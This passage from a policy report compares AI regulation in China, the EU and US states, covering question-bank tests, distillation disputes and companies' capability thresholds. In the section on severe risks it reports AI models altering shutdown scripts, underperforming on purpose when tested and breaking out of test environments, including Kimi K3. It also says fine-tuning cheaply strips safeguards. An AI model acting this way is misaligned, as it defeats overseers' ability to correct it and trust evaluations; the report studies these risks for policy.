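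The pass rate is also an average, so a model that gives 70 bad answers out of 1,000 passes whether those answers are mildly sexist jokes or working instructions for a bomb. This is reasonable for everyday content, since no model is perfect and one bad joke does little damage, but a regulator concerned with severe risks would care much more about the worst answer than about the average.

### The move towards severe risks

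The 2024 TC260 document did mention such risks in its general provisions. It said companies should be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and should pay attention to the use of AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard leaves the paragraph out.

The subject moved into a separate series of policy documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the warnings in these frameworks developed. The first framework said it could not be ruled out that a future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, described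 a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before such a bid for control, and added a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival.

The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), also describes reports of models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the reliability of safety evaluations. The same concern applies to China's own question banks, because a model that recognises a test can give approved answers during the assessment and different ones later.

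Framework 3.0 also sets out how to grade risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. These factors cover what a model can do and how people use it, but not its training compute, so the approach is closer to the EU's criteria for designation than to the EU's compute threshold. But the frameworks are guidance, and a high score doesn't require a company to file anything.

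A more specific scheme came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Their voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025, covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It sets "red lines" for intolerable levels of danger and "yellow lines" as early warnings. These are capability thresholds much like those of Western companies.

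China may eventually turn some of this into law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. As of early December, however, no known binding rule required Chinese developers to test a model for severe risks before release.

The Straits Times also reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A question bank built around the 31 risks would not have predicted this, because such banks test only what a model writes, not what it does with tools and network access.

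### New rules for companion services and agents

China's binding rules on "anthropomorphic" services, which cover chatbots that act like a friend or partner, took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research. The trigger is therefore how a product interacts with users, regardless of how capable the model is.

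Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, step in when a user seems dependent, and respond to extreme distress. Guo (2026) explains in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that they also can't flatter users excessively or manipulate them emotionally into bad decisions. The system also includes security assessments and algorithm filing.

Some companies removed features before the rules began. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots, both announced that they would shut down their customised AI characters on 15 July, and some users complained that they were losing long-term companions. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao described the shutdown as a "product adjustment" and that one observer thought both companies might also be cutting a business with poor commercial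 prospects. If the rules were the main reason, the trigger led the companies to avoid the duties by dropping the feature, an effect that no pass rate would capture.

China has also started to regulate agents. Guidelines from May 2026 call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and leave final decisions with the user. In June, China adopted a standard that gives agents a common identity system (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The system could help investigators find out whose agent caused an incident. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact that includes promises on security and oversight (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*).

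These measures come closer to addressing the problem of an agent escaping from a test. But they mostly cover how companies should design and manage agents, and none is known to set a level of ability at which extra duties begin.

### How many services have filed, and what happens to offenders

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications built on filed models had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported totals of 988 and 598 four months earlier, so filings had risen by about a quarter and registrations by 60%. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October was a companion service.

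The European Commission, by contrast, supervises perhaps a few dozen systemic-risk models. China can handle so many services because companies do most of the testing themselves and the tests take fairly little work. A small team can put a few thousand questions to a chatbot in a few days, while a capability evaluation in biology or cybersecurity needs specialists and can take weeks.

Less is known about enforcement. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement, driven by rules that require labels on AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names two apps that the regulator punished for breaking the labelling rules, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Regulators can spot a missing label by looking at a product, but they can't tell from the outside whether a company sampled its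 training data. The labelling cases are therefore little evidence of how honestly companies carry out the other tests.

### The case for the Chinese approach

The best argument for the system is its coverage. Any service that the public can use and that might influence them must be tested, however small the model or the company's revenue. Compute thresholds leave out thousands of weaker models that people use every day, and those models can still defame someone, give bad medical advice or encourage a teenager to self-harm.

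Companies also know what to expect, because China publishes the subjects, sample sizes and pass marks for its checks. They can work out from the standard, for example, that 24 wrongful refusals out of 300 is too many. The US, by contrast, keeps its cyber benchmark secret.

The 5% cap on wrongful refusals is a particularly good idea because it gives companies a reason to make their safeguards precise. Regulators elsewhere could copy it without copying China's political restrictions. Safety rules usually penalize companies only when a model answers requests it should refuse. No US rule, for example, limited how many harmless coding requests Fable 5's new classifier could block.

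Checking data and answers together is also useful. If a model often repeats a slur, a record of its data sources can help engineers find out why, and fixing the data may work better than training the model to suppress the slur. An inspector who looked only at answers couldn't tell which one the engineers had done.

### The objections

The most serious objection is that the system enforces censorship. The same pass mark that discourages racist answers also discourages accurate ones about subjects the government wants to control. The limit on refusals makes this worse in one respect, because the model can't simply refuse questions about sensitive history and has to give an acceptable account of it. The data rules also remove sources from the training data from which the model might have learned a different account. This is an objection to the list of risks more than to the method. Another country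 could use question banks with a different list, though its government could always add to it.

In its introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, CSET says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. If almost no company can fully comply with the consent rule for personal information, for example, officials will either ignore the rule or enforce it selectively, and neither makes the filing more informative.

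Companies also write their own test questions. The standard specifies how many questions they must include on each risk but not how difficult the questions must be, so a company that wants to pass has an incentive to choose easy ones. The standard also recommends using a question bank to improve the model, and it does not require companies to keep separate questions for the final test. Officials and outside evaluators can use the same standard to run their own tests, which would catch the worst cases, but how often they do so is not publicly known.

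For severe risks, the exemption for private use is probably the largest gap. A Chinese company running an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach would not have to file, because it would not be offering a service to the public. It is also unclear whether the rules cover the release of open models. They apply to services that people reach through an app or a programming interface, and a developer could argue that publishing a model's weights for download is not such a service. The filing rules would apply to anyone who then used those weights to build a public chatbot in China, but not to someone who used them privately to write malware.

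The rules also don't help much against dangerous models from abroad. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could threaten the country's critical infrastructure. The Interim Measures let the authorities block a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, but a hacker in another country could still attack a Chinese power grid using a model that has no users in China and was never filed with Chinese regulators.

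## Models made from other models

Most developers fine-tune a model that another company has published, or distil a larger one, rather than train a model from scratch. Either method adds almost nothing to the count of training operations, yet the new model can be far more capable than the one it started from, or have lost its safeguards. Legislators have therefore tried to write rules that take into account which model a new one was made from.

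### What 800,000 samples did for six small models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and six smaller models trained to do the same. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the smaller models. DeepSeek had an unfinished version of R1 write solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added some 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and factual questions. It then fine-tuned four of Alibaba's open Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on all 800,000, without reinforcement learning.

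The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
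| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and got nine tenths of R1's mathematics score. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model without a teacher, and that version scored only 47%.

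The fine-tuning took very little compute. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the model trained on 8 billion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Alibaba had trained the original Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the fine-tuning added 0.04% to that total. Even if each sample had 30,000 tokens and the fine-tuning made three passes over the data, it would have added 0.4%. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training, the fine-tuning would cost about $2,500 by the lower estimate.

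Distillation is cheap only because other people have already paid to train the teacher and student models. The smallest student, which started with the least ability, also gained the least. But developers can now download a strong student and, in many cases, a strong teacher.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to answer dangerous requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Doing this to the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. US government testers had identified that model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. At DeepSeek's prices, $5,000 buys about 3 × 10^21 operations.

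Some changes don't need any training. The committees also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act recognises that a company can modify someone else's model into a new one, but it doesn't specify how large the modification must be. The European Commission filled this gap in its 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies another's model normally becomes the legal provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B:

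3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than the 10^25 operations that put a new model in the upper tier. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to alter Llama, costing about $20 million, without becoming its provider. Removing the safeguards for $5,000 would take about one four-thousandth of the compute the rule requires.

The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Under a fixed limit, a company that lightly retrained a huge model could become a provider while one that rebuilt a small model did not. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For someone modifying Llama, this fallback limit is about a quarter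 of the normal one.

In the lower tier, a modifier that becomes a provider needs documentation and a copyright policy only for its own changes. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of the upper tier. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

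A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the fraction is only an indicator of such a change. The R1 models show that such a change can take little compute. DeepSeek used well under 1% of the Qwen and Llama models' original compute to change what they could do, so by the fraction Alibaba and Meta would remain the only providers. Even if a different company had turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, it would have used too little compute to count as a provider by this measure. According to the estimate Erben and colleagues used, post-training took about 20% of R1's total compute, which is a quarter of the amount used in earlier training.

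The rules also leave a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above the threshold, but the second company used only 22% of the original's compute, which is too small a fraction to make it a provider. The first company didn't do the extra training, so neither clearly has to notify anyone.

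The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. In its public FAQ, it presents the high threshold as support for innovation, since most fine-tuning brings no new duties. That is reasonable for a company adapting a model to answer insurance questions, but the same threshold also exempts someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

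The EU's rules for counting compute towards its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations also favour distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. The count includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a new model builds on, but not the compute used to train a teacher. A model built on the weights of Llama 3.1 405B therefore starts above the threshold, while a model trained from scratch on Llama's answers starts near zero.

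### Derivatives and distillation in state law

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold instead of a fraction. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much compute is 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much.

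Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible and had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the "covered model derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Derivatives included exact copies and copies combined with other software. The tool used in South Korea would fit the second category if the model inside it were large enough. The rule meant that someone had to think about derivatives before a model was released, but it was also a heavy burden for developers of open models, who would have had to anticipate what strangers might do with them.

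However, the California Legislature's wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $5,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The bill partly made up for this gap by requiring the developer's tests to address the risks of later modifications, and it defined modifications to include removing safeguards.

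For a while, New York went further. The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered both frontier models and models distilled from them. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. It covered a distilled model only if the computing used for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

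At DeepSeek's prices, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly two thousand times what the 32-billion-parameter R1 model needed. The clause would have covered a large company distilling at scale, but almost no one else. It also referred to a "smaller" model, so it might not have covered a student model as large as its teacher.

Hochul signed an amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. As in California, later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations, but a teacher model's compute doesn't.

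The new wording also leaves open whether the count for a fine-tuned model includes the operations the original developer used. If it does, a startup that spends $100 on fine-tuning a frontier model would have "trained" a model above the threshold, though it would face only the lighter duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. If it doesn't, hardly anyone who modifies a model will ever qualify. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

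### China's rule on filed models

China puts the duty on the company that offers the service. The 2024 technical document behind the country's filing tests told companies building a public service on another company's model to choose a model its maker had already filed with the authorities.

This requires any business that wants to serve the public to show where its model came from, so the regulator doesn't need to find every descendant. The requirement suits a government that already requires permission before launch. It doesn't cover private use, and it applies only to the model the service runs on. An Alibaba chatbot complies because it runs on a filed Alibaba model, whatever other models helped to train that model.

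The four approaches compare as follows:

| Rule | Descent through weights | Descent through outputs | Who answers for a lightly modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | New provider above a third of the original's compute | Teacher's training not counted | The original provider, by implication |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No clause | The original developer, with a gap for cheap fine-tuning |
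| RAISE Act | Fine-tuning counts towards 10^26 | Covered above $5 million in the first version, dropped in the amended one | Unclear |
| China | Public services must use a filed model | No clause | The company offering the service |

### The distillation disputes of 2026

None of the rules in the table currently applies to a model because it was trained on another model's outputs. The EU requires providers to name the general-purpose models that generated their synthetic training data in the public summary of training data, but this information doesn't change which duties apply. In 2026, distillation became the subject of a dispute between governments.

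In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that laboratories routinely use it on their own models. It complained that competitors had broken its terms of service, and that copies made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), by September it had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation.

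Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, often through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

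China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also said China would retaliate against any punishment. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar case in June, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He was speaking to the state-run Global Times for Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Both replies defend distillation in general but don't address Anthropic's more specific charge about fraudulent accounts.

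Distillation on this scale could supply much of a model's post-training, but the company would still have to do the pretraining. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to transform its six small models, a twentieth of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation. But if each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would add up to only about 2% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

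Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the distillation period they give would still end before either release. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and was unavailable for most of that month, and officials were already worried about Kimi by 20 July, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot would therefore have had about three weeks of access. These problems don't refute the accusation, but a regulator could hardly assign legal duties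 on such imprecise evidence.

### Proposals to restrict models by origin

American officials have considered treating Chinese origin as a reason in itself to regulate a model. In 2025 the Commerce Department examined whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to their technology without a licence. By July 2026 the administration was instead considering limits on government purchasing and security warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions for theft by distillation, and China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism", as AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reports. In Congress, a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese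 ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The newest idea is to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. It isn't clear whether the plan has much support inside the administration, and so far officials have not restricted the models or punished their developers.

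The House committees' report proposes further measures, including a sourcing standard, an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product), and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

All of these need a definition of a Chinese model, which is difficult to write. Meta trained the weights of R1-Distill-Llama-70B in the United States, and DeepSeek then adjusted them in China. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained". The American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and the US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi partly on American models. If they are right, Composer 2 is partly derived from American models through a Chinese one.

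A model's origin is also a weak indicator of how dangerous it is. Origin may be a sensible reason to worry about dependence on a foreign supplier or deliberate sabotage. But for hacking or biological weapons, an American open model of equal ability poses much the same risk once someone has downloaded it.

### Whether outsiders can establish ancestry

Whether a model's parent can be identified depends on how the model was made from it. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so someone who has both models can compare them and recognise the parent. This works for open models that developers have merely renamed. If the new model is available only through a company's programming interface, outsiders can't see its weights and have to rely on disclosure or a regulator's power to inspect.

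Distillation leaves much weaker traces. A student trained from scratch shares no weights with its teacher. It may copy the teacher's phrasing or even give the teacher's name as its own, but a model can pick up both habits by accident from the many chatbot texts on the internet. The teacher company's records of who asked what are better evidence. They can show that a competitor collected millions of answers, but not what it did with them, and the company that holds the records is usually the one making the accusation.

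An AI bill of materials would help honest companies, but it is complete only if every contributor records the models it used. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The bill of materials for those products would then omit the original model and everything it was built from.

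Responsibility is just as hard to assign. The person who removes an open model's safeguards creates the danger, but may be anonymous, abroad, or a criminal who won't file paperwork. The original developer is easy to find but can't recall the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control. The developer can do much about a model's descendants only before publishing it.

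### Testing the new model instead

A capability test avoids most of these problems. An evaluator could measure R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's mathematical ability with an exam, without knowing anything about Qwen, R1 or the 800,000 samples. Testing the finished model would also reveal a large gain from a small modification, which the EU's fraction misses.

Someone has to run the test, though, and there are far more fine-tuned models than evaluators. A regulator could reduce the work by having evaluators test an open model before release, assuming that someone will modify it. They would fine-tune it, remove its refusals, connect it to tools, and measure what it could then do. One thorough test of the parent model would cover most of the inexpensive modifications that other people might make. It wouldn't cover distillation from a stronger teacher released later, so a popular open model would need retesting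 as better teachers appear.

Lineage is still useful after a model has been tested. An evaluator who knows that a new model is a light modification of a tested one can concentrate on what changed. A record of lineage also helps with flaws that tests miss. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave. If researchers discovered a hidden flaw in a version of Qwen, Airbnb and Thomson Reuters would need to know whether their own systems descended from it, which they couldn't learn from capability test scores.

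## AI companies' own capability thresholds

AI companies began using capability tests to decide how to handle their models before any government did. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Companies first wrote these policies voluntarily, but the EU and California now require some large developers to have one.

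In its framework, a company names an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons, sets a capability threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company applies the required safeguards or holds the model back. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed a release only if the model was well below the thresholds or the company already had the next level of safeguards in place. A model close to a threshold therefore needed the same safeguards as one that had crossed it.

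A few companies instead base their thresholds on the harm a model could help cause. The Frontier Model Forum calls these outcome-based thresholds and gives Meta's 2025 framework as an example. Meta describes a catastrophe and the ways someone could use a model to cause it. Testers then assess whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible by giving an attacker help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

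### Kinds of evaluation, from cheap to expensive

The easiest evaluation to run is a set of questions with known answers. Anthropic used virology questions that include images to test Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026. A computer can mark the answers, so testers can repeat the set on every version of a model. The score measures the model's knowledge, but making a weapon also takes planning and laboratory skill.

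Agent tasks resemble real work more closely. Testers give the model software tools and a multi-step job, such as designing DNA fragments that would evade the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. These tasks take more effort to build, and someone has to improve the prompts and tools each time the model fails for a trivial reason.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a dangerous project and judge how much it helps. Anthropic had over a dozen experts rate Mythos Preview's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Experts can spot a plausible plan that would fail, which an automatic scorer may miss, but their ratings are still opinions. Several found that the model helped most in fields they knew least, and one warned that this might be because people miss errors outside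 their own field.

The most expensive method is a controlled uplift trial. Testers give two groups the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet, and compare the results. The difference, called uplift, is the closest available measure of whether a model makes people more dangerous. Anthropic needed biologists with PhD-level training to work for up to 16 hours each, so its groups were small. The trials also measure written plans, and someone with a perfect plan could still fail in the laboratory.

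The time that testing takes also affects which version of a model gets tested. Anthropic ran the automated tests on several versions of Mythos Preview but had time to use only an earlier one for the red-teaming and trials. It used the automated scores to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one. The red-teamers and trial participants used a version without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, so the results describe the underlying model rather than the product with its safeguards.

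### What a failed test leaves open

If a model completes a task, it can do that task, unless it had seen the answers in training. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. To prove that the ability is absent, they would have to show that no method could elicit it.

Mythos Preview did worse than two older Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, at designing DNA to evade screening, though it was strong on the other automated tests of known biological weapons. The score doesn't show whether the model is really worse at that task or the test failed to bring out what it can do. Anthropic also admitted finding oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model.

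Testers may miss some of what a model can do, so under AI companies' frameworks, a company has to consider whether it can rule out a dangerous ability. It can do so only if the model scores far enough below the threshold to allow for what the testers may have missed. As models improve, their scores get closer to the threshold, and companies have to treat more models as dangerous without proof that they are.

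### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic first faced this problem with Claude Opus 4. At the time, the company's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its earlier models had operated under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

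The main evidence from human participants came from an uplift trial in which they wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, who worked for up to two days. One group used only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The internet group averaged 25%, and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports an uplift of 2.53 times.

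Anthropic's own risk estimate treated an uplift of 5 times as a significant added risk and anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable. The result was therefore within the acceptable range, but close to the limit. With such small groups, a few points could have changed the outcome. If the internet group had scored 20%, the uplift would have been:

63 ÷ 20 ≈ 3.2

A ratio is also an awkward measure here because nobody can score above 100%. If the internet group had scored 40%, the uplift could not have exceeded 2.5 times, even if the other group's plans had been perfect.

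Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

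After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them. The most important are classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. They are designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks, exempted vetted scientists from some blocks, and made the weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

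Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and block some harmless requests, but customers could still use Opus 4 for almost everything.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology and switched on the matching safeguards. ChatGPT agent was a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and other software. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

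The fixed date in OpenAI's definition is useful because, if testers compared each model only with last year's, each increase in help might look small even as the total grew large. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview likewise measured uplift against the tools of 2023.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview against two biological and chemical thresholds. The lower one is about the same as the threshold for Opus 4 and concerns known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

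Anthropic had decided that a median red-team rating of 2 out of 4 would be a meaningful sign that the model had reached the lower threshold. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would suggest it had plausibly reached the higher one. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

In an uplift trial, biologists wrote full laboratory procedures for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures per procedure notable.

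| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet. But the table also shows how uncertain the results of these trials are. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using its predecessor, perhaps because the predecessor's group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The model working alone did about as well as the people it was helping, so trials with people may soon be of little use for measuring what the model adds.

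Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the higher threshold. It found it hard to judge whether the model had reached the lower one, and applied safeguards at least as strong as those for Opus 4. This uncertainty made little difference because the safeguards were already in place.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, not because of biology. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks by itself. On a test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary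 (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. None of the four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, covers hacking either. Anthropic had run the right tests and acted on the results, but it had not promised to do so. A company with less money or a closer rival could have had the same results and released the model without breaking such a policy.

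### Effective compute as a signal to test again

A full set of evaluations takes a lot of time, so companies need a rule for when a model has changed enough to need one. Early frameworks used effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A model trained with twice as many operations as an earlier model, using methods that get twice as much out of each operation, has four times the earlier model's effective compute. Under its earlier policies, Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and from 2024 also after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. OpenAI used a factor of two in its first framework, from December 2023, and Google DeepMind aimed for a factor of six in its first, from May 2024.

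This rule catches improvements that a plain compute threshold misses. If a developer makes its methods four times as efficient, it has to test again even though it used no more operations. The rule also adapts to the pace of progress. In an example in Anthropic's current policy, compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A developer following the fourfold rule would then test this often:

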